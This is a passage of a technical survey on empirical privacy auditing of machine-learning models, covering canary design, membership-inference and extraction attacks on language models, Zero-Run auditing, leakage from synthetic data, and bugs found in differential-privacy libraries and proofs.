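They also used the one-run method of Steinke and colleagues to audit a model trained with differential privacy. At a proven ε of 4, the lower bound was about 1, even though the attacker saw only the final model's loss and trained no reference models. With similar access to image classifiers, the optimised canaries of Dagréou and colleagues gave a bound of only 0.21 at the same proven ε.

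### Canaries sampled at high temperature

Audit results from canaries made of tokens that exist only for the audit may seem irrelevant to real users, who never write such tokens. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, instead use a language model to write canaries that resemble the private data. They make the canaries unusual by raising the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. At a temperature of 0.8, the canaries read like ordinary office emails. At 2, they start sensibly and drift into nonsense, and at 3 they are mostly nonsense in a mixture of scripts.

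To write these canaries, the auditor needs to know the format of the private data but not its contents. The auditor can therefore read the canaries and plant several copies without exposing anyone.

The team fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on emails from the energy company Enron. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. They planted 3,000 canaries in the training data and held out another 3,000 as controls, then scored each by how much fine-tuning had raised its log-probability. This method uses the pretrained model as the reference, so they didn't need to train a separate one.

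With ten copies of each canary, the attack separated the highest-temperature canaries perfectly from their controls. Canaries made of random tokens worked much worse unless the team planted 30 copies. The best temperature depends on how much the trained part of the model can memorise. In a smaller Gemma model, it rose from about 1 with the smallest LoRA matrices to 2 with the largest. When the team trained all the weights, the attack detected even random-token canaries perfectly.

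They also tested single copies of canaries in a model trained with clipping and very little noise. Only the sampled canaries gave an estimated μ above 1.35, which corresponds to a true positive rate of 75% at a false positive rate of 25%. The proven μ was about 13,000, so the guarantee was meaningless, but the other canaries would have made the leakage look modest.

These values of μ are estimates rather than lower bounds, because Mitchell and colleagues report the highest μ over many thresholds. Results from ten copies apply to the ten as a group, and under Gaussian differential privacy they imply a μ only one tenth as large for a single copy.

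### Strong attacks on pretrained models

Ordinary text in a pretrained model is harder to test for than fine-tuning data, which often comes from a small dataset, or planted canaries, which are unusual by design. Attacks that don't use reference models often do little better than guessing on such text, which could mean either that the attacks are weak or that the models leak little.

For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2 on web text. The models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial models. The team attacked them with LiRA, using 128 reference models for most tests.

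When each model trained once on the amount of text usually recommended for its size, the attack did better than chance but not very well, with an AUC between 0.547 and 0.699 that did not rise steadily with model size. When all models trained on the same amount of text, larger models were more vulnerable.

Hayes and colleagues found that repeating training data made a model more vulnerable. They trained one model with 44 million parameters for one pass over a full dataset, and another for two passes over half of it. Both processed the same number of tokens, but the attack's AUC was 0.620 for the first and 0.744 for the second. Longer texts and those seen late in training also tended to be more vulnerable.

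An attack with an AUC above 0.5 can still be unreliable on individual texts. Hayes and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds and measured how often the attack recognised each member. The rate was close to 50% for many texts, and its standard deviation between runs averaged 14 percentage points. A later version of the study, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that many decisions are statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss.

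The scores are more useful for ranking texts. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores in one model, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected by chance, since half of all the candidates were members. But if only 1% of the candidates had been members, the same evidence would imply that about 2% of the highest-scoring texts were members.

### Extraction of particular works

A model can reveal that a text was in its training data without being able to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 members by giving the model the start of each text. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest one. These models were small and trained on each text only once, so the result does not rule out extraction from larger models.

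Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models with public weights. Most models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model reproduced almost the whole of that book when given only the first few words.

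An average extraction rate over random passages can hide the fact that a model reproduces a particular work. Suppose a model can reproduce one of 200 equally long books in full and nothing from the others. A random sample of 1,000 passages would include about five from that book, giving an extraction rate of about 0.5%, even though the rate for that book is 100%. An auditor who wants to know whether a model reproduces a particular work has to test passages from that work.

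### Members and non-members from different sources

Hayes and colleagues could choose the training data at random because they trained the models themselves. An auditor of a finished model often has to compare texts known to be in the training data (members) with texts written after training (non-members). This comparison is biased because the two groups can differ in date, topic or style.

Suppose the members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023. Cebere and colleagues consider an algorithm that produces the same output whatever its training data. Its true ε is 0, but a classifier can still identify most members from their vocabulary and topics without querying the model. An audit that treated these correct guesses as leakage would wrongly report a violation.

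This problem affected much of the early research on language models. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers had proposed more than ten new attacks within months and mostly tested them on data collected after the models' release. Hayes and colleagues note that attacks had reported AUCs of about 0.8 in such tests but often barely beat guessing in controlled ones.

Datasets that seem similar can still be easy to tell apart. Cebere and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish Enron emails from another email collection and reached an AUC of about 0.98 without using a language model. In a standard collection of wildlife photographs, their classifiers separated training images from test images with an AUC of up to 0.847, even though both sets came from the same camera locations.

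*Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi et al., 2025) uses cryptographic hashes, access keys and shortened web addresses that are already in the training data. These strings are random but follow a fixed format, so an auditor can generate any number of new ones from the same distribution. Comparing a real hash with new ones resembles an exposure test, except that the secret was already in the data. The result measures how well the model memorises such strings, which may differ from how well it memorises ordinary prose.

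### Zero-Run auditing

For other kinds of text, Cebere and colleagues developed Zero-Run auditing, which doesn't require retraining the audited model. The method estimates how easily members can be recognised without the model and corrects for this.

1. Collect examples known to be in the training data and examples known to be outside it.
2. Train a separate classifier to estimate each example's propensity score, π(x). This is the probability that an example x in the audit is a member, judging only by its features.
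3. Attack the audited model and guess which examples are members.
4. Correct for the information in the propensity scores, then calculate a lower bound with a one-run method.

The classifier in step 2 must not use the audited model's losses or internal representations. Otherwise it could count real leakage as a difference between the two groups, and the correction would remove it.

#### The composition correction

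One correction treats the examples' features as if they were the output of an earlier mechanism that had already leaked some information about membership. Suppose every propensity score lies between η and 1 − η. The features then contribute at most

ε_shift = log((1 − η)/η).

If scores range from 20% to 80%, the correction is log 4, or 1.39. An auditor whose uncorrected lower bound is 3 subtracts 1.39 and attributes the remaining 1.61 to the model. If a small fraction of scores may fall outside the range, the auditor also adjusts δ.

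This correction is valid but overly conservative. The auditor bases the amount subtracted on the example that is easiest to recognise, even though most examples might have scores near 50%, where features reveal almost nothing.

#### The conditional correction

The other correction treats each example separately. By Bayes' rule,

log odds of membership = log(π(x)/(1 − π(x))) + log(p₁/p₀),

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the observed model if x was in the training data and if it was not. The first term comes from the features and the second from the model. Under ε-differential privacy, the second term cannot exceed ε.

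The auditor randomly discards some guesses to remove the contribution of the features. Suppose the auditor is testing the claim that a model leaks nothing, and an example's features alone make it 80% likely to be a member. If the auditor guesses "member" and keeps that guess with probability 62.5%, the chance that the guess is both kept and correct is 50%, the same as for a coin toss. The auditor then counts the correct guesses that remain and applies the one-run limit.

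Cebere and colleagues' experiments used a stricter version for trade-off functions. It keeps a guess with probability min(π, 1 − π) / max(π, 1 − π), where π is the example's score. It always keeps a guess about an example with a score of 50%, but keeps only a quarter of guesses at 80% and about 1% at 99%. The auditor can improve the result by focusing on examples whose features reveal little.

The propensity scores are estimates. To allow for error in them, the team retrained the classifier on 600 random resamples of separate data, calculated a bound each time and reported a value near the bottom of the range, aiming for 95% confidence overall.

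### Zero-Run results on images and text

Cebere and colleagues first tested both corrections on a simple noisy sum with a known μ of 2/3. As they made members easier to recognise from their features, the uncorrected audit began to report more leakage than was possible. Both corrected audits stayed below the true value. The composition correction quickly stopped detecting any leakage, while the conditional correction remained useful when the difference between members and non-members was moderate.

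They then audited image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using generated images as non-members. An existing image generator produced realistic pictures, but classifiers could distinguish them from real ones with an AUC of at least 0.915, so they had to build a generator that matched the training data more closely.

With the new images, the lower bound on μ was between 0.58 and 0.62 for a network trained from scratch, and between 0.03 and 0.08 for a linear classifier trained on top of a fixed pretrained network. Each range covers four ways of estimating propensity scores, so the difference between the two training methods holds for all four.

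The text experiment used GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The members were 64-token passages, and another copy of GPT-2-small generated the non-members. The classifiers separated real from generated passages with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.68, and the audit kept 60–70% of its effective sample after correction. The ranges below cover six ways of estimating propensity scores.

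| Epochs of fine-tuning | Bound on μ without correction | Bound on μ after conditional correction |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.73 | 0.17–0.21 |
| 75 | 1.40 | 0.50–0.58 |
| 150 | 1.86 | 0.67–0.76 |

The audited passages were the same at every stage, so differences between real and generated text cannot explain why the corrected bound rose. The model's performance on new text also got worse, as expected if it was memorising its training data. At a μ of 0.67, the best attack on equal numbers of members and non-members is about 63% accurate. Training made far more passes over the text than is typical in pretraining, so the results do not show that Zero-Run auditing can detect leakage after a single pass.

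### What Zero-Run auditing requires

The auditor must know for certain which examples were in the training data. The proof also assumes that the examples are independent draws from fixed member and non-member distributions. Real datasets often violate this assumption. For example, emails quote earlier emails, and wildlife cameras take nearly identical pictures in succession. If a non-member closely resembles a training example, the model may respond to both as it does to training data, and the audit may miss real memorisation.

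The two groups must also overlap. If an example's features already reveal whether it is a member, a correct guess is not evidence that the model leaks its training data. When Cebere and colleagues applied the correction to the two email collections, the lower bound fell to zero. They prove that no method can audit a model if the groups do not overlap at all.

The estimated propensity scores must not understate the differences between the groups. Overstating the differences only lowers the bound, but missing one can produce a false violation. For instance, an auditor whose text encoder ignores dates might fail to correct for differences in dates between the groups. The resampling method does not solve this problem, and its confidence level holds only approximately, under conditions that an auditor cannot check.

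Cebere and colleagues therefore recommend trying several classifiers and publishing the audit data and propensity scores. If a critic can then build a classifier that recognises members more accurately than the published scores allow, the audit's correction was too small.

### Auditing a generator or only its synthetic data

An organisation may keep its model private and release only text that the model generates. The attacker then has less information, but Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Canary's Echo* that the text can still reveal what was in the training data. They also found that canaries designed for auditing models work less well here, because very unusual text has little influence on what a model normally writes.

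One attack on the synthetic text counts pairs of neighbouring tokens and uses the counts to estimate how likely each canary is. Mitchell and colleagues instead fine-tune a second language model on the synthetic text, then audit that model for the original canaries. A canary can slightly change the choice of words or topics throughout the text without appearing in it, and the second model can combine these small changes.

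Mitchell and colleagues generated 100,000 emails from their fine-tuned Gemma model and compared the two attacks. They had planted ten copies of each canary.

| Canary | Estimated μ, token pairs | Estimated μ, second language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled at temperature 2 | 0.16 | 2.50 |
| Sampled at temperature 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| Real opening with a generated ending | 0.27 | 2.04 |
| Real email | 0.23 | 1.45 |
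| Random tokens | 0.20 | 0.61 |

The estimates in the middle column are hard to distinguish from chance because the team again chose the most favourable threshold. They also used a simpler form of the token-pair attack than Meeus and colleagues, who compared several synthetic datasets. The gap between the columns may therefore overstate the new attack's advantage over the original.

For canaries sampled at temperature 2, the attack on the synthetic emails had a true positive rate of 33% at a false positive rate of 1%. Attacks on the model itself were much stronger and perfectly identified the highest-temperature canaries. Releasing only the emails therefore gave substantial but far from complete protection. With three copies of each canary, the highest μ from the emails fell to 0.70, and it came from canaries sampled at temperature 0.8 rather than 2 or 3.

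Synthetic tables pose similar risks. A hospital might publish artificial records based on its cancer patients, and an insurer could use them to test whether an applicant was one of those patients. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks that use synthetic tables alone or with other data from the same population. Across 48 datasets and nine kinds of generator, no attack was always best, and higher-quality synthetic data tended to leak more.

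They recommend running all 13 attacks in their software and reporting the strongest result. This makes an auditor less likely to miss leakage, but the strongest result needs the same correction as any other result chosen after seeing the data.

### Phantom disclosures

A generator can produce a real person's phone number by chance, so finding one in synthetic data does not prove a leak. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, estimate how often this happens, without planting canaries or accessing the generator. They randomly divide the original records into two halves and let the generator use only one. They then search its output for rare details, such as a phone number that belongs to only one person in the collection. They call a match with someone in the held-out half a "phantom disclosure", because the generator never received that person's record.

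If the generator learned nothing from its training half, matches should divide about evenly between the two halves. Under ε-differential privacy, the expected share from the training half is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is also the limit on the probability of a correct guess in a one-run audit. If A is a lower confidence limit on the training half's share, then ε ≥ log(A/(1 − A)).

The team tested several collections. They asked a language model to rewrite records without copying sentences or including personal details, and also generated records from fine-tuned models.

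| Synthetic data | Details compared | Matches, training half | Matches, held-out half | Lower limit on training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance records, ordinary fine-tuning | personal details | 492 | 271 | 59% |
| Finance records, DP-SGD at ε = 10 | personal details | 15 | 11 | 30% |
| Postings, rewritten | personal details | 116 | 5 | 84% |
| *New York Times* comments, rewritten | word sequences | 1,358 | 10 | 31% |

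The finance collection contains many fictitious personal details, and after ordinary fine-tuning the synthetic records matched 492 details from the training half. Judging by the held-out half, about 271 of these matches would have occurred anyway, leaving an excess of about 221. The lower limit of 59% gives a bound on ε of about 0.4. The rewritten postings give a bound of about 1.6, so asking the model to remove personal details did not reliably protect people. With DP-SGD, the matches were consistent with chance.

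Raw counts can also overstate the evidence of leakage. For the newspaper comments, almost all the matches came from the training half, but the lower limit was below 50%. One copied comment can contain many overlapping word sequences, so a large number of matches may come from only a few people. The test accounts for this by counting how many matches each record contributes.

Comparing meanings instead of exact words revealed much more leakage. For unusual newspaper comments, the similarity between a real record and its closest synthetic record separated the training half from the held-out half with an AUC of 0.93, and the corresponding lower bound on ε was 5.3. The rewritten comments used different wording but often kept the distinctive content.

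An auditor can also test a finished model by prompting it directly. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on sequences of medical codes from hospital records. They gave it part of a patient's record, with any codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis removed, and checked whether it predicted that diagnosis in more than 30% of its continuations.

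With only basic facts such as age and sex, this never happened. With the first 50 codes, it happened for 202 patients in the mental health test, and 72% of those predictions were correct. But a correct prediction doesn't necessarily come from memorization. In one case, the model predicted HIV after a laboratory result that is common among people with the virus.

Tonekaboni and colleagues were more concerned about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations. They thought the prompt contained too little information to justify this and flagged the case for further tests. But alcohol abuse is a common cause of falls, so the model may have learned the connection from other patients. An auditor could check by training a model without this patient's record and seeing whether it makes the same prediction.

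## Comparing the audit with the proven guarantee

An empirical lower bound above the proven ε points to a mistake. If the bound is below the proven ε, the true ε lies somewhere between them. Both conclusions require the two numbers to describe the same quantity.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

The audit's lower bound on ε and the proven upper bound must use the same δ, because ε rises as δ shrinks. Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1 corresponds to an ε of 3.1 at δ = 0.001 and 4.4 at δ = 0.00001. An auditor who measured a lower bound of 4 at δ = 0.00001 and compared it with the guarantee of 3.1 at δ = 0.001 would wrongly conclude that the developer's claim was false.

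The audit and the guarantee must also use the same unit of privacy. In Knolle and colleagues' study, leakage for some patients exceeded a limit that covered only single records. The definition of neighbouring datasets must match too, since the ε for replacing a record can be more than twice the ε for adding or removing one. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* reports that privacy software often leaves this definition unclear, which also leads to faults in the code. A program may use the number of records freely if neighbouring datasets always have the same size, but must keep that number private if they differ by an added record. The paper recommends that software make its users choose a definition, as Google's accounting library does.

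A guarantee proven for randomly sampled batches holds only if training samples its batches that way, so comparing the audited and proven values also requires that both use the same sampling scheme.

The auditor has to state a confidence level, because a valid 95% bound is too high in up to one audit in twenty. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, audited a fine-tuned image classifier five times at each privacy setting. At proven values of 1, 2 and 4, the average bounds were 0.67, 1.62 and 3.64, and the highest were 1.37, 2.10 and 4.28. They do not regard the highest bounds as violations, because each exceeded the proven value by less than the standard deviation between runs. Five valid audits have up to a 23% chance of producing at least one bound that is too high, and that chance was greater here because they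 chose their thresholds on the same data they used to compute the bounds.

### A refuted guarantee

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) used an audit to refute the published guarantee for Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. The method clips the inputs to each layer and the error signals that flow back through it, instead of clipping each gradient. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with an ε of only 0.21 at δ = 0.00001.

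The team tried 25 mislabelled digits as canaries, chose the most detectable one, and set a loss threshold with further models. They discarded all of these models, then trained 100,000 new ones with the canary and 100,000 without it. The attack saw only the final model's loss on the canary. It labelled 4,922 models in the first group and 174 in the second as trained on the canary. At a confidence level of 99.99999999%, the true positive rate was at least 4.491% and the false positive rate at most 0.274%, so

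ε ≥ log((0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274) > 2.79.

This is 13 times the claimed value. According to Tramèr and colleagues, 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claim at 99% confidence, which would take about eight hours on one graphics processor.

The team had to read the code to find the mistake because the audit did not show where it was. The noise in each layer has to match the largest effect that one record can have on that layer's gradient, which was 0.01 with these settings. The code divided this by the batch size, 4,096, as if it were averaging clipped gradients. But the loss function had already divided each record's error by the batch size before the clipping. One record could therefore still shift the gradient by 0.01, and the noise was 4,096 times too small. An error of that size could allow an ε far above 2.79, so the audit refuted the claim but did not show how much leakage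 was possible.

Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier projects with very similar mistakes. They suggest a check that requires no attack. If one record can shift the gradient of a batch by at most s, the gradient of a batch of B records cannot be longer than B·s. The faulty code failed this check. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which makes the model considerably less accurate.

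### Checking the code step by step

An auditor who can run the code and see inside it can look for such mistakes directly. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* introduces a tool for this called Re:cord-play. In a private program, some functions read the data and add noise. Everything else, such as the program's loops and settings, should behave identically whether or not a particular record is present, and Re:cord-play tests whether it does.

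1. Run the program on a dataset. At every call to a noise-adding function, record the input, the settings, the output and the state of the random number generator.
2. Run it again on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers. At each of these calls, return the recorded output instead of computing a new one.
3. Compare the two runs. Since the noisy outputs are identical, a different order of calls or a changed setting must come from the private record.
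4. Measure how far the input to each noise-adding function moved, and check that this does not exceed the limit the program used to set the noise.

Suppose a program counts records, doubles the count and adds enough noise to hide a change of 1. Adding a record changes the doubled count by 2, so the tool reports a mismatch at the line that adds the noise. If the auditor doesn't trust a noise-adding function, a second version of the tool runs that function many times on the recorded inputs and estimates how much it leaks. This requires far less computation than repeating the whole program.

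The researchers tested 12 open-source libraries on small artificial tables and reported 13 violations. These are the main faults:

| Library | Fault |
|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | clips the data, then calculates covariances from the unclipped original |
| Diffprivlib | uses only the lower end of a variable's range to set the noise in linear regression; takes the list of classes from the data in logistic regression |
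| Synthcity | bases a decision on a private score without noise; can set the noise to zero |
| Private-PGM | underestimates how much one record can change a score |
| MOSTLY AI | counts the privacy cost of two noisy releases only once; looks at the raw data to decide which steps to run |
| dpmm | takes the range of each variable from the data |
| Opacus | calculates the expected batch size from the private number of records |

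They found no violations in the parts they tested of OpenDP, JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy, PipelineDP and Google's differential privacy library.

These faults vary in severity. If only one patient in a dataset has a rare diagnosis, a list of classes taken from the data reveals with certainty whether the dataset includes that patient's record. The fault in Opacus matters mainly for small datasets. Another fault, in SmartNoise SQL, makes the software report a higher ε than necessary, which reduces accuracy but doesn't weaken privacy.

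The researchers stopped at the first bug in each program, so their counts can't be used to rank the libraries. Passing the test means only that the tool found no bugs on the datasets and code paths it tried. The tool would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. It also depends on developers to mark the functions and settings it should check.

### Random batches in the proof, shuffled batches in the code

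A program can do what its developers intended and still lack the guarantee they report, because the proof is for a different procedure. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes that each record enters each batch independently at random. Many developers instead shuffle the dataset and cut it into batches of equal size, but report the ε for independent sampling. Shuffling is faster because the computer can read the data in order and graphics processors work best with fixed batch sizes.

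The difference matters because random sampling often leaves a record out. With 100 batches per epoch and a 1% chance of entering each, a record misses the whole epoch about 37% of the time. Shuffling uses every record exactly once, so the attacker knows it is in one of the batches.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured how much this matters, at a time when no one had a tight proof for shuffling. They used the zero-out definition of neighbouring datasets, which makes the two sampling schemes comparable. In their worst case, every ordinary record contributes −1 to its batch. The target contributes +1 if it is present, and an empty record contributes 0 if it is not. After subtracting what a batch of ordinary records would give, the attacker has one noisy number x_t for each batch t. All of these are centred on 0 except one, which is centred on 2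 if the target is present and on 1 if it is absent. The attacker doesn't know which batch that is, so the likelihood ratio for one epoch adds up all the possibilities:

Λ = Σ_t exp((2x_t − 2)/σ²) / Σ_t exp((x_t − ½)/σ²).

When training lasts several epochs, the attacker multiplies the ratios from each epoch. With one epoch of 100 batches and σ = 1, the audit's lower bound on ε was 4.01, while the proof for random sampling gives an ε of 0.73.

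The team then took 101 combinations of noise, batches and epochs from two studies that trained private image and language models with shuffling. They simulated the worst case 10 million times for each combination. About two thirds of the combinations showed a substantial gap. The table gives the largest gap for each dataset.

| Dataset | ε for random sampling | Lower bound with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
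| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (photographs) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Persona-Chat (conversations) | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The excess for CIFAR-10 is too small to mean much, because the team chose thresholds on the same data. The others are too large for this to explain, so the reported guarantees are false for these settings. The published models may leak less than this about real people, because the simulated attacker chose every record and saw every update.

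A weaker guarantee still holds for shuffled training. If the attacker knows which batch contains the target, each epoch gives them one Gaussian observation with μ = 1/σ, and E epochs together give μ = √E/σ. The MNLI settings have 50 epochs and σ = 0.73, so μ is 9.7 and ε is about 87. The true ε for those settings is therefore between about 13 and 87.

Annamalai and colleagues also audited real training runs. For a small network trained on clothing images with a claimed ε of 1, the lower bound on ε was 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. The attacker inserted the canary's gradient in one batch and an opposite gradient in each of the others, which made the canary's batch easier to find. When the attacker could insert only the canary's gradient, the lower bound never exceeded the claimed ε. Because that simpler attack gives nearly tight bounds for random sampling, an auditor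 might rely on it and miss the problem with shuffling.

In a test on CIFAR-10 with a claimed ε of 1, the team could show with 1,000 models that the attack's errors fell below the trade-off curve for random sampling, but needed 10,000 to show that ε itself exceeded 1.

Some programs shuffle less thoroughly, either by shuffling only a small part of the dataset at a time or by forming the batches first and then shuffling their order, which always keeps the same records together. At a claimed ε of 0.1, the audit's lower bound was 0.09 with full shuffling, 0.29 when the program shuffled 1,000 of the 10,000 records at a time, and 1.00 when it formed the batches first. The team found 290 public code files for non-private training that form the batches first, and about 10,800 that use the usual order.

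### Four reasons for a low bound

If the audit's lower bound is below the proven ε, the result is consistent with a correct guarantee, but the gap can have several causes, each of which requires a different test.

| Cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Too few samples | calculate what the best possible attack could certify with the same number of models |
| Poor attack or canary | change the attack or canary, and keep the access and number of models the same |
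| Attacker weaker than the proof assumes | repeat the audit with all the access that the proof allows |
| Loose analysis | look for a tighter proof, or solve a special case exactly |

A quick calculation of the sample size can save an auditor a lot of wasted effort. Annamalai and De Cristofaro used 100 models with the canary and 100 without it in most of their audits. A proven ε of 1 at δ = 0.00001 corresponds to a μ of about 0.27, so even the best attack would have false-positive and false-negative rates of about 45%. With 100 models on each side, the upper confidence limit on each rate is about 55%, which gives a lower bound of zero on ε. The auditor would need roughly 350 models on each side for such an attack to typically give a bound above zero. Their average bound of 0.08 on MNIST at this setting is therefore almost no evidence about the attack or the proof.

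If a new attack raises the audit's lower bound with everything else unchanged, the old attack was not the best one, but even if the new attack fails to raise the bound, another attack could still do so.

An audit with full access can show that an analysis is tight, at least for the strongest attacker. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, the audit's lower bounds came close to the proven ε when the attacker saw every update. But an audit can't prove that an analysis is loose, because only a proof can lower the upper bound. For example, the filter that Modi and colleagues added to DP-SGD lowered the audited ε but not the proven one.

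### Releasing only the final model

These causes are hardest to separate when the attacker sees only the final model. The standard proof assumes that the attacker sees every update, but most developers publish only the final model. The noise in later steps might hide what an earlier step revealed. Researchers have proved that this happens for convex losses, but those proofs do not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

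A short calculation shows when hiding the updates cannot help. Suppose a canary takes part in all T steps and always pushes the same parameter by C. The final model contains a total push of TC, plus noise with a standard deviation of √T·σC. This gives

μ = TC / (√T·σC) = √T/σ,

which is exactly the value for an attacker who sees every update.

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot confirmed this on CIFAR-10 networks in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024). They inserted such a gradient at every step and compared only the parameter's first and last values, and the lower bound matched the proven ε. In a network with only 68 parameters, the other records interfered with a randomly chosen parameter, but the audit was again nearly tight when the team picked the parameter that moved least in a simulated run.

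If the canary takes part only in every k-th step, noise builds up between those steps, and the same calculation gives a μ smaller by a factor of √k. When the proven ε is 10 (μ = 2), this attack could certify an ε of at most about 3.8 for k = 5 and 1.6 for k = 25, even with unlimited runs. Cebere and colleagues also found that the gap between the audit and the proven guarantee widened as k rose from 1 to 25.

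The proof cannot rely on this extra noise, because the canary might affect the gradients of other records in later steps. To see how much difference that could make, the team designed a loss for a single parameter. The canary pushes the parameter once, in the first step. In later steps, all the other gradients point one way if the parameter is above C/2 and the other way if it is below, so they carry the effect of the push forward. With batches that were large relative to the noise, the parameter's final value revealed as much as the first step had, so hiding the updates gave no protection. With small batches, the leakage fell at first, then levelled off above zero. For convex losses, it would keep falling towards zero.

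*It's Our Loss* (2024) used a loss function that stores information from every step in the final model, and its audit also matched the guarantee from the standard proof. Together, these results show that no better guarantee can hold for all non-convex losses, but they do not show whether the losses people actually use give more protection.

### Choosing the starting weights

Annamalai and De Cristofaro studied a more realistic attacker, who plants an image and sees only the final model's loss on it. The attacker also chooses the model's starting weights, which the proof for DP-SGD allows. Choosing the weights is plausible when a developer fine-tunes a model that someone else has published.

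The researchers first trained the model on separate data of the same kind. This made the gradients from ordinary images smaller, so the canary, a blank image, stood out more. On MNIST, this training cut the average length of the clipped gradients in the first private step from 1.00 to 0.51. The table gives lower bounds averaged over five audits.

| Proven ε | MNIST, random start | MNIST, chosen start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, chosen start |
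|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

The low bounds with random starting weights were therefore partly due to a weak attacker. With only 100 training images, the bounds at a proven ε of 10 rose to 7.41 on MNIST and 7.01 on CIFAR-10. The bounds fell when the clipping limit was much larger than the actual gradient norms, because raising the limit adds noise without enlarging the canary's gradient. The extra noise also made the model less accurate.

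The gap between the audit's estimate and the proven guarantee almost closed when DP-SGD trained only the last layer of a large pretrained network. At a proven ε of 10, Annamalai and De Cristofaro report their best average estimate as 8.30 in their introduction but 9.33 in their results. The choice of starting weights made much less difference here.

### Scoring a different image

Auditors usually test for a canary by measuring the model's loss on that same canary. The loss on a different image may reveal the canary's presence more clearly, because training on the canary also changes the model's predictions on other inputs. In *Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2024) started with a blank canary and adjusted the pixels of a copy to make the losses of models trained with and without the canary as different as possible.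 They then measured the losses of separate models on the adjusted copy. The canary in the training data stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of the attack.

At a proven ε of 10 on MNIST, the average lower bound rose from 4.39 to 4.91. The best version of the attack maximised the squared difference between the two average losses divided by the sum of their variances. The improvement was clear over ten repetitions, but at proven values of 1 and 2 it was much smaller than the variation between runs. The attack also needs enough models to design the image well. With 128 models instead of 512, the bound was only 4.44.

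A better test image therefore closed about a tenth of the gap. This study and the one on starting weights both used every record in every step. The earlier calculation shows that the standard proof is tight for some models trained this way, even when the attacker sees only the final weights. A proof of a smaller ε would have to rely on properties of the particular network and data, or assume that the attacker sees only predictions. If no such proof is possible, the remaining gap is due to weak attacks or too few models.

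### The last-iterate heuristic

With random batches, hiding the updates may help more. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, estimate how much by assuming that every record's gradient stays the same throughout training, as it would if the loss were linear. With C = 1, the final model then gives the attacker a single number to test:

without the canary: N(0, Tσ²)

with the canary: Binomial(T, q) + N(0, Tσ²)

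N(0, Tσ²) is the noise from all T steps. The binomial term is the number of batches that contained the canary, if each batch includes it with probability q. The ε for telling these two distributions apart is exact for linear losses. For neural networks it is only a heuristic, but developers can calculate it before training.

The researchers compared the proven guarantee with audits of CIFAR-10 classifiers and of a Gemma 2 language model fine-tuned on conversations. The standard ε in the table is the proven upper bound.

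| Model | Batch size | Standard ε | Heuristic ε | Audit's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Smaller batches greatly raised the standard ε but barely changed the heuristic, the audit's lower bound or the model's performance. Developers use very large batches to keep the standard ε down, but Steinke and colleagues suggest that such large batches may be unnecessary for developers who release only the final model.

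The audits' lower bounds also stayed well below the heuristic. In a separate test, the researchers set the gradients of all the other records to zero and simulated training 100,000 times each with and without the canary. The lower bound then came close to the heuristic, except in very short runs. The same gradient attack did much worse with real training data, where planted images worked better than planted gradients. Planted gradients usually work better when the attacker sees every update.

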